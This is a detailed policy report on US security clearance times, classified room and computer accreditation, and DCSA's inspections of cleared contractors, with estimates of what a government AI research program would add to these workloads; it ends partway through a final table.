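The Energy Department decides on its own contractors' clearances, and it was much faster than DCSA. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90 percent of its Top Secret cases took about 141 days in all, and its Secret cases about 93, according to its representative in ISOO's transcript of the March meeting. Much of the difference was in adjudication, which took the Energy Department 29 days for Top Secret and 16 for Secret. But its workload was far lighter. It completed about 3,150 initial cases that quarter, while DCSA had about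 12,000 industry cases waiting for adjudication in February.

There are also doubts about the data officials use to oversee clearances across the government. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GAO found more than 60 percent of the data it selected from fiscal year 2024 was not reliable enough. This does not show that DCSA's 2026 averages are wrong, but it is a reason to leave some slack in project schedules that rely on them.

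### How a backlog moves

DCSA spent the winter of 2025–26 clearing its backlog of investigations. Donna McLeod, a DCSA adviser, told the March meeting that the agency had worked with the FBI to reduce a backlog of name checks, adopted new investigative standards and expanded its expedited reviews. Adjudicators then could not keep up with the finished investigations.

| Industry cases pending | End of September 2025 | 21 February 2026 |
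|---|---|---|
| Top Secret level, investigation | 12,300 | 4,900 |
| Secret level, investigation | 11,500 | 8,600 |
| Top Secret level, adjudication | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Secret level, adjudication | 4,200 | 9,100 |

The number of industry cases pending across investigation and adjudication fell from about 29,600 to 25,600, or 14 percent. The number under investigation fell by 43 percent, but growth in the number awaiting adjudication offset most of that drop. Adjudicators were also handling incident reports and cases that continuous vetting had raised.

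McLeod expected a significant effect on waiting times in the next quarter, because adjudicators were quickly closing new cases that needed no further enquiries. But in the September figures, adjudication was the longest stage at both levels. The effort may still have worked, because an agency that averages the age of completed cases can report longer times while it works through old ones, even if new applicants are moving faster.

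New demand has made recovery harder. Requests for initial investigations, including those from industry, have been high since February 2026, and the number of pending investigations rose again in the third quarter of the fiscal year. Tom Giancoli of DCSA told the September meeting that the total was still lower than at the start of the fiscal year.

A government AI program would add to this demand. If 500 AI research groups each requested 20 clearances at about the same time, DCSA would receive 10,000 more cases, equal to about 40 percent of the industry cases pending in February. Hiring more investigators would not help much unless DCSA also hired adjudicators.

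### New computers and AI tools

GAO put the government's clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in 2018, partly because of problems with computer systems. The replacement system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), has also had problems. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison 2026) reports that GAO's concerns about the NBIS schedule remained unresolved in September 2026.

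DCSA has also changed which system contractors must use. In March it was preparing to move the functions for starting and reviewing clearance requests from NBIS to another system, DISS, with delivery expected in June. Industry has to prepare about 26,000 users for such changes, and its representatives asked DCSA for a clear schedule and a say in the design before testing begins.

The agency has greater hopes for artificial intelligence. In June it said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours", DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. A DCSA official described a more modest effort to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the result to a human.

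In the September figures, the average investigation still took 97 days for Top Secret and 59 for Secret, not hours. AI may well have shortened some tasks within an investigation, but an applicant has to wait for all of them. Even if AI eliminated the investigation stage, a Top Secret case would still take 146 days at the current averages for the other two stages. To make a large difference, AI would also have to speed up adjudication, where officials judge questions such as whether an applicant's relatives abroad create a risk.

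### Continuous vetting

Cleared contractors' employees used to be fully reinvestigated at regular intervals. DCSA (2026) announced in May that it would no longer require these reinvestigations, and it stopped accepting requests for them in June. It now relies on continuous vetting, which checks records automatically for new problems between formal reviews. Executive Gov reports that everyone enrolled must also submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

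About 984,000 industry employees are in the system, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. ClearanceJobs reports that figure, but Jamison gives 948,000 from the same meeting, so one of them probably swapped two digits. DCSA is also enrolling contractors' employees in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new criminal records linked to fingerprints already on file. It is starting with people whose fingerprints the government received in May 2018 or later.

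The old system could miss an arrest or a serious debt for years. Continuous vetting can reveal these problems much sooner, but someone still has to check whether an alert matters. An arrest record may belong to a different person, or a court may have dismissed the charge.

Unresolved alerts have become a separate cause of delay. Coleman told the September meeting that they had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Many of these employees were still doing their existing classified work, but an open alert could stop them from moving to another contract. Contractors cannot reliably predict when DCSA will resolve an alert, and the published clearance times do not include the wait.

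DCSA says it has trouble reaching some of the people concerned, who may have changed employers or left cleared work. Industry representatives proposed involving the facility security officer earlier, since the officer usually knows whether the person still works for the company and how to contact them. But a new DCSA website lets employees deal directly with the agency, and some security officers fear being left out.

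Figures from the Department of Homeland Security suggest that most alerts are minor. The department handled more than 500,000 in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days, and rated 92 percent low risk. But it rated 2 percent high risk, which would be more than 10,000 alerts. DCSA has not published comparable figures for industry and says it is gathering more data.

These delays could be a particular problem for AI research groups, whose staff often move between projects. A researcher might have a valid clearance and the right skills but be unable to join an urgent experiment because of an unresolved question about a debt. A program could reduce the disruption by keeping several cleared people for each important role, though the ban on a cache of cleared employees limits how many it could keep.

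### Refusals, hearings and the 98 percent

If DCSA is inclined to refuse or revoke a contractor employee's clearance, the employee receives a "statement of reasons" that sets out the concerns. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is independent of DCSA, first checks the statement for factual and legal errors. In 2025 it reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, about one in eleven. It completed 95 percent of these reviews within 45 days.

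The employee can then answer the concerns at a hearing before an administrative judge, where both sides can call and cross-examine witnesses. For contractors' employees, this nearly always happens before they lose the clearance. In rare cases, the government suspends access first.

Before 1960, people in clearance hearings often could not see the evidence against them, and some had lawyers who were not allowed to speak. The Supreme Court ruled against such procedures in *Greene v. McElroy* in 1959, and President Eisenhower established the present protections the following year. Soldiers and the Defense Department's own civilian employees still lack some of these rights.

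Few people need a hearing. According to ISOO's transcript, Perry Russell-Hunter, the office's director, told the March meeting that about 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, if a program put forward 10,000 AI researchers, about 200 would be refused.

The share of AI researchers who could not get a clearance could be higher than the 98 percent approval rate suggests. That rate includes people undergoing reinvestigation, who had already passed at least once. It also reflects today's defense workforce, whereas AI researchers may have more relatives, colleagues and financial interests abroad. It leaves out people who never enter the process, such as non-citizens and those who expect to fail. A laboratory could therefore lose a large part of its team to the clearance requirement even if DCSA refused almost nobody.

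The approval rate is also a poor measure of how well the screening works. If one applicant in a thousand intended to steal secrets, a perfect system would refuse only those people and approve 99.9 percent. A careless system could approve the same share, including every thief. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how many approved people later betrayed their trust, as some cleared insiders have, and how many of those refused would have done so. The second number cannot be observed, because people who are refused a clearance don't get access to classified information.

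## What rooms and computers does classified AI work need?

Cleared researchers cannot run classified experiments in their own offices until the government has approved both the room and the computer. An AI training run may last for weeks on racks of servers, which can't be locked in a safe each evening like a removable drive holding a secret report. A small group working at the Secret level might get both approvals within a year of starting the clearance process. A group that needs intelligence material will probably wait about two years or longer, and one Defense Department official has suggested four years.

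### Four places to work

| Place | What it suits | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Government site | Groups that can use the host's computers | The host agency |
| Approved safe | Papers and removable drives | DCSA approves the storage, and the safe must be a government-approved model |
| Open storage area | Server racks and material in constant use | DCSA, or in some cases the contractor |
| SCIF | SCI | An intelligence accrediting authority |

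A company that works at a government site doesn't have to build anything. But an AI group there is limited to the host's chips and software, and has to wait its turn to use them. Shared commercial sites, which the Defense Department is testing, would have similar drawbacks.

Even a safe can be hard to get. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approves the models and is phasing out some older ones. According to ISOO's minutes of the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, one contractor said it had spent over a year trying to get the account number it needed to order a replacement, although its contracting officer had already agreed to the purchase.

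Some contractors' employees also have portable kits that connect to SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. The kits store no data. Employees use them at home, but under the current interpretation of the rules, they cannot use them inside their own company's approved facility. Jeffrey Spinnanger of the Defense Department called this absurd, since an employee might have to take a secret call in a parked car with the windows up. He promised to fix it. An AI researcher could use such a kit to read or discuss results, but not to train a model.

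### Building an open storage area

An open storage area is a locked room where classified material can stay out overnight, on desks or in server racks. It is replacing the older "closed area". A group that wants its own Secret-level cluster will usually need an open storage area.

DCSA's *Open Storage Area Self-Approval Tasks Workflow Job Aid* (2026) gives the construction rules as a checklist. The walls, floor and ceiling must be permanent, attached to each other, and built so that a break-in leaves visible damage. The main door must be solid and have a built-in combination lock. Windows within 18 feet of the ground generally need protection against forced entry, and any window with a view of classified work needs a covering.

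Two rules are awkward for computer rooms. Servers need a lot of cooling, and any duct with an opening of more than 96 square inches, roughly a sheet of letter paper, needs bars, a grille, a sound baffle or an alarm sensor. Many computer rooms also have raised floors to make space for cables. The company must have procedures to prevent anyone from getting in under the floor, and the checklist includes a question about whether there are sensors there.

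Rooms for Secret and Top Secret material also need an alarm, which DCSA must approve before a certified company installs it. If the room has no other protection, someone must respond to the alarm within five minutes. With extra layers that DCSA has approved, such as fences, guards or cameras, the limit rises to 15 minutes for Top Secret and 30 for Secret. Responders must meet the limit 80 percent of the time. A start-up in an ordinary office park may find that the nearest guard is too far away, so it should check response times before signing a lease.

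Since January 2026, DCSA has let some contractors approve their own open storage areas for Secret and Confidential material, but it still approves every Top Secret area itself. When a contractor approves its own area, a qualified employee inspects the room, signs a form and sends it to DCSA with the floor plan and alarm certificate. The company can start using the room as soon as the form is in DCSA's system, and a DCSA inspector checks the room during the next security review.

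To qualify, a site must already have one open storage area that DCSA has approved. It also needs satisfactory ratings from its last three security reviews, or from its reviews over the previous three years. A new AI research group would have neither, so it would have to wait for DCSA to approve its first room. An AI company that puts its classified work in a new subsidiary would face the same wait even if the parent is experienced, because the parent's staff may not approve rooms at a subsidiary.

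Christopher Stolkey, an industry member of the advisory committee, told the March meeting that early reports from industry were positive. Established contractors that often need another room at short notice will benefit most.

### SCIFs and the wait of 12 to 18 months

A SCIF has to meet a separate standard, Intelligence Community Directive 705. Its builders may also have to guard against electronic equipment giving off signals that a nearby spy could pick up, a risk the government calls TEMPEST. Shielding a room against this can require rebuilding its walls.

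Stolkey also told the March meeting that accrediting a facility can take 12 to 18 months. He was talking about SCIFs and perhaps similar rooms for special access programs, since ISOO's transcript shows that he had already dealt with open storage areas and had moved on to what he called "705 and TEMPEST requirements". In its slides, industry blamed a "significant backlog at a single accrediting organization", which it did not name. A group that gets its accreditation elsewhere may have a shorter wait.

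Stolkey said companies were also having to tear out and rebuild walls in existing SCIFs, and few had spare space to work in meanwhile. A new government tool for assessing the TEMPEST risk seemed to be rating everything as high risk. He suspected that security chiefs with an extra million dollars would spend it on insider threats, cyber security and their supply chains.

Industry has an obvious interest in cheaper rules, but the argument is sound for AI. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, and copying it over a network or with an insider's help would be much easier than reconstructing it from stray signals.

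The rules on who can build SCIFs may also become stricter. In 2025 officials considered limiting the work to US citizens, which would exclude permanent residents. At the March meeting, the representative of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not know the status of the proposal.

No reliable published figures seem to exist for the cost of a typical SCIF or open storage area, but Spinnanger said that the Defense Department pays by far the largest share of the cost of SCIF-type rooms. A government AI program should therefore expect to pay for its contractors' rooms, directly or through higher contract prices.

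### Getting a computer system authorised

To get a computer system authorised, a contractor must appoint an information system security manager to prepare the case. The Department of Defense's rule sets out seven steps:

1. Prepare: the company assigns people and resources to managing the system's risks.
2. Categorise: it rates the harm that would follow if someone leaked the information, tampered with it or made it unavailable.
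3. Select: it chooses security controls to match those ratings.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and documents them in a system security plan.
5. Assess: it tests the controls and certifies to DCSA that they work.
6. Authorise: DCSA decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Monitor: the company keeps checking the controls, reports changes and inspects its own systems at least once a year.

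The company must also monitor what users do on the system. It can give the resulting logs only to a few privileged staff.

Unless the contract says otherwise, the company plans for a moderate need for confidentiality but a low need for integrity, or protection against tampering. This default suits AI research badly, because someone who secretly altered the training data could make a model misbehave in ways that are hard to detect. An AI program could require a higher integrity level in its contracts.

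DCSA oversees about 4,550 of these systems. William Vaughn, the deputy head of its cyber security office for contractors, told the March meeting that the usual count had been 5,000 to 6,000 until the agency and industry removed duplicate entries. GAO's figure of 5,500 probably included some duplicates.

DCSA takes an average of 64 days to assess and authorise a system, against a limit of 90. But it starts counting only when it has a complete and correct package, so the average leaves out the time a company spends designing the system, writing the plan and fixing mistakes, which could easily be longer for a newcomer. If the system will connect to SIPRNet, other Defense Department offices must also be satisfied before DCSA can begin.

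DCSA authorised 548 systems in the first five and a half months of fiscal year 2026, a pace of about 1,200 a year. If 500 AI research groups each wanted one system in the same year, they would add about 40 percent to that workload. The agency already has trouble keeping up in places, and over the same months it extended 119 existing authorisations, which it does when it cannot get to a site in time and does not want to interrupt the work.

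### Daily research on an isolated cluster

AI researchers download code, datasets and other people's models all the time, but a classified cluster cannot connect to the public internet, so each download takes several manual steps. Typically, someone downloads the file on an ordinary computer, scans it for malicious software, copies it to a disc or drive and carries it into the room.

This is manageable for code but slow for models. An open model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, enough to fill 30 ordinary DVDs. A portable drive would hold it, but once staff plug a writable drive into a classified machine, they generally have to treat the drive as classified, so they cannot simply take it back to an unclassified computer for the next download.

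Moving files out is harder. A site needs approval for a procedure called trusted download, in which trained staff check that a file contains nothing above the permitted level before copying it off the system. Staff can check a graph or a page of code by reading it, but they can't check billions of weights that way, and a model trained on classified documents may have memorised parts of them. An AI group should probably assume that any model it trains on classified data will have to stay in the room.

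Even software licences can require a trusted download. Some commercial programs check over the internet that the customer has paid. An isolated machine can't do this, so staff may have to take a code from it to the supplier and bring back a licence file. Leonard Moss, an industry member of the committee, said that sites with trusted download approval were in good shape and that others should consider applying for it.

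Updates also need more planning. The company has to review changes to the system and identify any that affect security, because these may require a new authorisation. Editing a training script should not normally require one, but installing a new operating system or adding a network connection might. A group used to installing updates as soon as they come out would do better to install them in scheduled batches.

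Staff must also date and mark their classified drafts, and treat any draft older than 180 days as a finished document. The company must inventory its Top Secret material every year, although it need not number each file on an authorised system. A training run can save hundreds of intermediate versions of a model, so the group would need software to label and delete them automatically.

The most costly mistakes are spills, which put classified information on a system not approved for it. Spills made up nearly 60 percent of the security violations that DCSA recorded in fiscal year 2025, according to Executive Gov. The agency that owns the information decides how the company must clean up, and can either require it to destroy the drives or accept a less drastic method.

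Solid-state drives, which are standard in AI servers, are hard to wipe because they keep data in spare areas that ordinary overwriting may miss. Companies have asked for alternatives to destroying them. In October 2025, DCSA published a guide with some options that a company can propose to the information's owner, but Spinnanger said the problem was far from solved. He asked companies for more examples from data centers, where a spill may involve many drives at once.

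In AI work, a single stray document could cause a large spill. If a secret report slipped into an unclassified training set, copies could end up on every server, in the backups and in each saved version of the model. The report's owner might order the company to destroy dozens of drives, and the company might also have to delete the model and retrain it.

### A timeline for a small cluster

Suppose the 30-person start-up described earlier has settled its ownership problems and wants eight servers in its own office for Secret research. Times in the table are measured from the day DCSA sends its welcome email. The times for building and equipping the room are assumptions, since no official averages exist.

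| Step | Days | Basis | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the company and its key officials | 221 | 45-day filing deadline plus 176 days to investigate and adjudicate an average Secret case | Days 0 to 221 |
| Build the room | 90 | Assumption | During the wait for clearance |
| Install the servers, test the controls and write the security plan | 60 | Assumption | During the wait for clearance |
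| Install the alarm and get DCSA to approve the room | 60 | Assumption | Days 221 to 281 |
| Get DCSA to authorise the system | 64 | DCSA average | Days 281 to 345 |

Taking these steps one at a time would take the company 495 days, or about 16 months. It could finish in 345 days, or just over 11 months, if it built the room and prepared the cluster while waiting for its clearance. But it would then be paying for the room and the servers before knowing whether DCSA would clear it. The last two steps probably cannot overlap much, because DCSA is unlikely to treat the system package as complete until the room is approved.

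The cluster might then be ready before the researchers are cleared to use it. An average Secret clearance takes 197 days from the request, so if the company can request the researchers' clearances only after it has its own, they would wait until day 418. Temporary clearances could let them start when the cluster is ready.

Work with SCI would take much longer. An average Top Secret case takes 223 days to investigate and adjudicate, so the officials would be cleared on day 268, nearly nine months in. If SCIF accreditation started then and took 12 to 18 months, the room would be ready after a total of 21 to 27 months, and the computer would still need approval. Spinnanger thought 48 months was a reasonable estimate for SCI work, counting from when the government defines what it needs. He attributed much of the delay to rooms and computers being approved one after the other.

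AI hardware changes quickly by comparison. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has aimed since 2024 to release a new generation every year. If the start-up ordered its chips at the beginning, its Secret-level cluster would be about one generation behind. On Spinnanger's estimate, a group that ordered chips at the start of an SCI project would be about four generations behind. Ordering later helps, but the company needs the servers in place to test the security controls. In this example, it would have to install them by about day 160, six months before it could use them for any classified work.

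Being one generation behind is tolerable, since large cloud companies expect to use their servers for five or six years. Regular upgrades would be a bigger nuisance, because new chips may count as a change that affects security. If they do, the company would have to update its plan and wait for another authorisation. At DCSA's average speed, a group that replaced its chips every year would then leave the new ones idle for about two months each year.

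## How does the government inspect cleared contractors, and what does it find?

Once a contractor is approved, DCSA periodically checks that it still follows the rules. The agency completed 4,634 of these security reviews in fiscal year 2025, about half as many as its schedule requires. Most of the open weaknesses it has recorded concern procedures, training and paperwork, and only about one in nine concerns computers. An AI site would be harder to inspect than most because nearly everything worth checking there is on a computer.

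### From selection to rating

Each year, the chief of every DCSA field office plans which sites to review. According to GAO's April 2026 study, a software tool called Safeguard helps them choose by scoring each site on 17 risk indicators. Headquarters also issues annual guidance to bring forward reviews of Secret-level sites that have gone more than three years without one, sites under FOCI that have gone more than 18 months, and sites with technology that foreign adversaries seek.

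DCSA normally notifies the company before a review, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, part of the NISPOM rule, allows unannounced visits. Inspectors can examine any area or container under the company's control, though a company representative must be present when they look inside a container that isn't approved for classified material. The company must arrange private interviews with employees and provide relevant personnel and security records on request.

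Two kinds of inspector carry out most inspections. An industrial security representative conducts the review and, between reviews, advises the company and receives its reports of violations and suspicious approaches. An information system security professional checks the classified computers and also assesses new systems before DCSA authorises them, so a rush of new systems leaves less time for reviews.

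One representative can review a small site with no classified material in a day, while a large site needs a bigger team and more time. Sites connected to SIPRNet may also get a separate cyber inspection. DCSA prioritizes connections that have not received a moderate or low risk rating in the past two years, according to ISOO's minutes of the March 2026 advisory committee meeting.

At the end of the review, DCSA rates the site superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. GAO did not publish how many sites received each rating, so its study does not show how many contractors come close to failing. Companies complain that DCSA's regions apply the rules differently. Allyson Renzella of DCSA told the March meeting that the agency wants a consistent process but that outcomes can differ with the risk. Similar laboratories in an AI program that spans several regions might therefore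 get different ratings.

A site rated satisfactory or better exchanges letters with DCSA about how it has dealt with any problems, within 15 days for vulnerabilities and 30 days for administrative findings. Inspectors are supposed to carry out a formal compliance review within 120 days of a marginal rating and within 30 days of an unsatisfactory one.

If a company can no longer adequately protect classified information, DCSA can invalidate its facility clearance, which blocks new classified work but gives the company a chance to fix the problem. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company refuses or is unable to fix the problem, or if it has repeatedly shown that it cannot be trusted with classified information.

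A small contractor that lost its clearance could no longer do classified work. The threat of losing clearance may be less convincing to an AI laboratory that the government relies on, since the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude after deciding to drop Anthropic.

### What a company must do between reviews

Because inspectors rarely visit, the company has to do most of the checking itself. Its senior management official must stay fully informed about the site's classified work. Cleared employees get an initial security briefing, refresher briefings and a debriefing at the end. Employees with security duties need extra training for them.

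The company must also report events that could affect its own clearance or an employee's, such as damaging information about a cleared employee, suspicious contacts and changes in the company's ownership. If someone breaks the rules, the company may have to report who was to blame. An AI researcher who got an odd request from abroad for unpublished results should tell the facility security officer, who would pass it on to DCSA. In DCSA's 2023 analysis of suspicious contacts, software was one of the three technology categories that foreign collectors targeted most.

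Reporting a change of ownership can be slow. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA's current computer system, NISS, accepts only one change at a time and that approval can take a year. A start-up that raised money twice in that year might be unable to file the second change within the required period of about 30 days.

Every contractor's insider threat program must combine warning signs about employees from sources such as personnel files, security records and computer logs. Related companies can share one program, but each cleared company must formally appoint the official who runs it. A one-hour course designed by industry meets the training requirement, as an alternative to DCSA's five-hour course. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), issued in May, clarifies existing duties for these programs and has no legal force of its own.

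Many of these programs seem to exist mainly on paper. In half of the focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants said that contractors often failed to carry out the programs effectively. One inspector asked a five-person company about its program and was told, "we look at each other and that's it". An AI start-up of 30 people might be tempted to give a similar answer, but it would have more information to review, because a classified cluster keeps logs of what its users do.

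The company must inspect itself at least once a year. It checks its classified work, documents and computers, as well as its insider threat program, and writes a formal report that it keeps until after the next DCSA review. The senior management official certifies to DCSA that the inspection took place and that the company has corrected any problems.

Self-inspections are meant to make up for the long gaps between DCSA's visits. But participants in six focus groups said that when a self-inspection was poor, they usually found problems, and some described companies signing the form without doing the inspection. Others worried about the quality of the security staff. One recalled a facility security officer, who also owned the company, saying, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer". Small AI groups could be especially prone to this problem, because the person in charge of security will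 often also be a researcher or manager.

### Violations and vulnerabilities

GAO studied the program between October 2024 and April 2026 at a House committee's request. It analysed DCSA's records for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 and interviewed officials from DCSA, the military departments and the National Archives, as well as industry members of the advisory committee.

In April and May 2025, GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about a quarter of the total. Each of the four regions had one group of industrial security representatives, one of computer specialists and counterintelligence agents, and one of managers. GAO invited all the managers and chose the other staff at random from both more and less experienced employees.

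Random selection makes it less likely that GAO heard only from the unhappiest staff. However, GAO counted a group as holding an opinion if even one participant expressed it, so agreement across all 12 groups does not mean that all 80 people agreed. Inspectors also have an interest in saying that DCSA needs more inspectors. DCSA's own records are better evidence of how much work it gets done.

DCSA had 815 security violation cases open at some point in fiscal year 2025. A violation is a breach of the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. The count does not measure how often anyone stole it. The percentages below come from the GAO study, and the numbers alongside them are calculated from those percentages.

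| Type of violation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Data spill | 58.9% | 480 |
| Improper storage | 11.5% | 94 |
| Access breach or unauthorised disclosure | 6.5% | 53 |
| Physical loss | 6.3% | 51 |
| Improper physical transfer | 5.6% | 46 |
| Other or not yet determined | 11.2% | 91 |

The 815 violations amount to about one for every 15 cleared sites. Contractors reported most of them themselves, so a site with no recorded violations may be very careful or may have failed to notice its mistakes. By the end of September 2025, DCSA had closed 576 of the cases, after an average of 67 days. The other 239 had been open for an average of 101 days.

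DCSA was also tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities at cleared contractors at the end of September. A vulnerability is a weakness that breaks the rules and that someone could exploit to get at classified information.

| Area | Open vulnerabilities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 231 | 22.4% | Weak insider threat procedures |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% | Missed refresher training |
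| Decisions on access | 162 | 15.7% | Inaccurate records of who has access |
| Reporting | 137 | 13.3% | Failure to report a suspicious contact |
| Computer security | 111 | 10.8% | No adequate plan for containing a spill |
| Ten other areas | 187 | 18.1% | Problems with storage or subcontractors |

These are the problems still open on one date, not all those inspectors found during the year. More than three-quarters had been open for 90 days or less, but one had been open for over 1,000 days.

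Computer security accounts for a small share of the vulnerabilities partly because most cleared sites have no classified computer. An AI group with its own cluster would give the computer specialists much more to check than most sites do, and it would have many chances to commit the most common violation, a data spill.

### Too few reviews

The number of reviews has recovered since the pandemic, when DCSA largely replaced them with remote monitoring.

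| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Field staff | Industrial security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | $109.4 million |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | $103.7 million |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | $102.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | $139.0 million |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | $163.2 million |

Spending rose by 59 percent between 2023 and 2025, but field staff grew by only 12 percent. Some of the money went into developing a new computer system, and headquarters staff grew from 100 to 150. DCSA says it has little freedom to move money from its much larger vetting budget to industrial security.

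DCSA completed 30 percent more reviews in 2024 than in 2023, the largest increase after the pandemic, with one fewer person in the field. GAO does not explain how. If the reviews became shorter, the rise in their number would overstate the improvement in oversight.

Defense Department policy sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for sites that hold classified material or have an agreement to limit foreign influence, and one every 18 months for all others. DCSA can schedule reviews earlier or later depending on risk. At 4,634 reviews a year for about 12,500 sites, the average interval is about 32 months.

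In fiscal year 2023, the baseline was reviews at 9,611 sites, and DCSA completed 38 percent of that number. GAO says in its summary that DCSA conducts less than 40 percent of its required inspections. That fits the 2023 figures but looks out of date, because DCSA completed 48 percent in 2025 if the requirement has stayed about the same.

Setting priorities can only partly make up for the shortfall in reviews. About a third of the sites are on the 12-month schedule, and reviewing them all on time would take roughly 4,170 reviews a year, or 90 percent of the number DCSA did in 2025. The remaining 10 percent would cover each of the other sites about once every 18 years.

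Long gaps between reviews seem to make problems worse. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year they delay a review, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. On the simplest reading, a site with two vulnerabilities after one year would have three to five after two years. Participants in 10 of the 12 focus groups also said that delays increased the risk. One participant recalled that when inspectors returned to sites after the pandemic, they found that companies had left many tasks undone, including computer security updates.

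The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. GAO did not publish the data behind the estimate, and DCSA used projections of undetected problems to ask for more money. Comparisons between early and late reviews can also mislead. DCSA tends to postpone visits to sites it considers safer, which would make delay look less harmful than it is. Inspectors may also search harder at sites that have gone years without a visit, which would have the opposite effect.

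### The request for 436 more people

In June 2023, DCSA's director told the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security that the agency had the resources to oversee only about 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as required. A staffing assessment with the same date put the figure at 40 percent. DCSA seems to have used different measures for the two figures.

The director offered three options, meant to close 100, 70 or 30 percent of the gap. DCSA recommended the first, which would have raised the field staff from 294 in 2023 to 730 over several years. The 436 new posts would have been for 230 industrial security representatives, 164 computer specialists, 25 field office chiefs and 17 leaders of computer specialist teams.

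The figure of 436 extra people was reasonable for the workload at the time. Field staff completed about 12 reviews each in 2023, so 730 people could have done about 9,000, close to the 9,611 required. At the faster pace of 2024, around 600 people would have been enough, so DCSA might have managed with fewer than 436 extra people, but it would still have needed far more staff than it had.

By September 2025, the under secretary's office had adopted none of the options. Officials there said the proposal did not link the money clearly enough to policy requirements and that they lacked the data to go further. DCSA officials said they had therefore been unable to hire more people for core work in the regions. DCSA's field staff grew by 36 in fiscal year 2025 but was still only ten people larger than in 2021.

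GAO's main criticism was that the under secretary's office had neither reduced the risk nor formally accepted it. The department could have changed the policy if it thought a review every three years was enough for a low-risk site, but it kept a schedule that DCSA could not meet.

Better software would help somewhat. Staff told GAO that NISS is slow and often unavailable, and that recording a task in it can take longer than doing the task. NISS also does not connect properly with the system for authorising classified computers, so computer specialists have to enter much of the same information twice. But participants in 11 of the 12 focus groups said they would rather have more colleagues than a better computer system.

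### Remote reviews and contract staff

DCSA has also tried to reduce the load on its regional offices by setting up a national center in 2019 to oversee non-possessing facilities remotely. The center now oversees about 5,000 sites, or 40 percent of the program. In June 2025 it had 11 government employees and 47 contract staff, or one person for every 86 sites.

DCSA later told the center to conduct remote security reviews as well, without giving it more resources. The center was due to increase its reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026, with help from eight people on loan from the regions. Even at 1,200 a year, reviewing all 5,000 sites once would take more than four years.

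Participants in all 12 focus groups criticised the center, saying it had too few staff, was slow to answer companies and did little to reduce risk. One regional inspector said every site they had taken over from the center was "a mess". Regional staff may judge the center harshly because it does part of their job from another directorate, but its own leaders also said it was understaffed. They said they could count the alerts it produced but found it hard to measure whether it made sites safer.

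Remote reviews can also miss problems that a visit would reveal. Participants in eight groups said that visits were critical for finding problems, and one estimated that 90 percent of problems were found that way. Reviewers can confirm over a video call that a company has written a procedure, but they are much less likely to discover that employees don't follow it.

In a separate pilot, Operation Torch, DCSA is testing whether contractor personnel can do more of the work in security reviews. The agency planned to assess the results in the summer of 2026. Contract staff might be quicker to hire than government inspectors, but using them would require strict conflict-of-interest rules, because a laboratory would not want someone from a competitor's consulting firm looking through its training methods.

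### What the Defense Department has changed

GAO recommended that the department give regional staff better tools for analysing risk, deal with the shortage of inspectors, assess the remote center, and consult users while building the new computer system. The department agreed with all four recommendations. In August 2026 it sent GAO a plan for carrying them out, but they are all still open, according to GAO's page on the study.

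To address the shortage of inspectors, the department says it has put two industrial security organisations under one layer of management and moved some DCSA employees into industrial security jobs. It has not said how many. DCSA also ended two awards for outstanding contractors in April to concentrate on core work, according to *An Important Update on our commitment to the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). That may free some staff time, but far less than the 436 posts DCSA had asked for would provide.

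The most important change will probably be a new review schedule. The current schedule is in the Department of Defense's manual for government agencies, *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), last changed in December 2021. In March 2026, Jeffrey Spinnanger said the revised manual was about to go to other offices for a month of comments. In August, the department still listed the new schedule as an action to complete over the next year.

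The department told GAO in April that it would base review intervals on threats and risks. It would also consider automating more paperwork and letting contractors share classified facilities. These ideas draw on the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The department promised initial findings and a proposed timetable by the end of December 2026 but does not expect to finish its full plan for dealing with the risk until the end of September 2027.

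Officials have also considered giving the military departments more of the work. The Air Force is still responsible for overseeing some cleared sites on its own bases, under its supplement to the Department of Defense manual *National Industrial Security Program* (2018). Extending that approach would reduce DCSA's workload, but the military departments would need their own inspectors.

Lengthening the interval between reviews would shrink the official shortfall without adding any reviews. With its 2025 output, DCSA could visit the sites now on the 12-month schedule every two years and all the others at intervals of just over three years. That schedule would at least be realistic, but if DCSA's estimate of the effect of delay is right, it would also leave more problems undetected.

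### What 500 AI sites would add

If 500 AI research groups kept classified material on their own premises, the current baseline would require 500 more reviews a year, equal to 11 percent of the number DCSA completed in 2025. If they all worked at other organisations' sites and had no foreign influence to manage, the baseline would require about 333 more a year.

The number of sites matters less than how long each review takes. A review of an AI cluster would have to cover its users, logs, software updates and file transfers, as well as its doors and safes. No published figures show how much staff time that would take. The table assumes that DCSA reviews all 500 AI sites every year, adds no staff, and spends its remaining time on the 12,500 existing sites.

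| Staff time for one AI review | Reviews left for existing sites | Average interval for existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an average review | 4,134 | 3.0 years |
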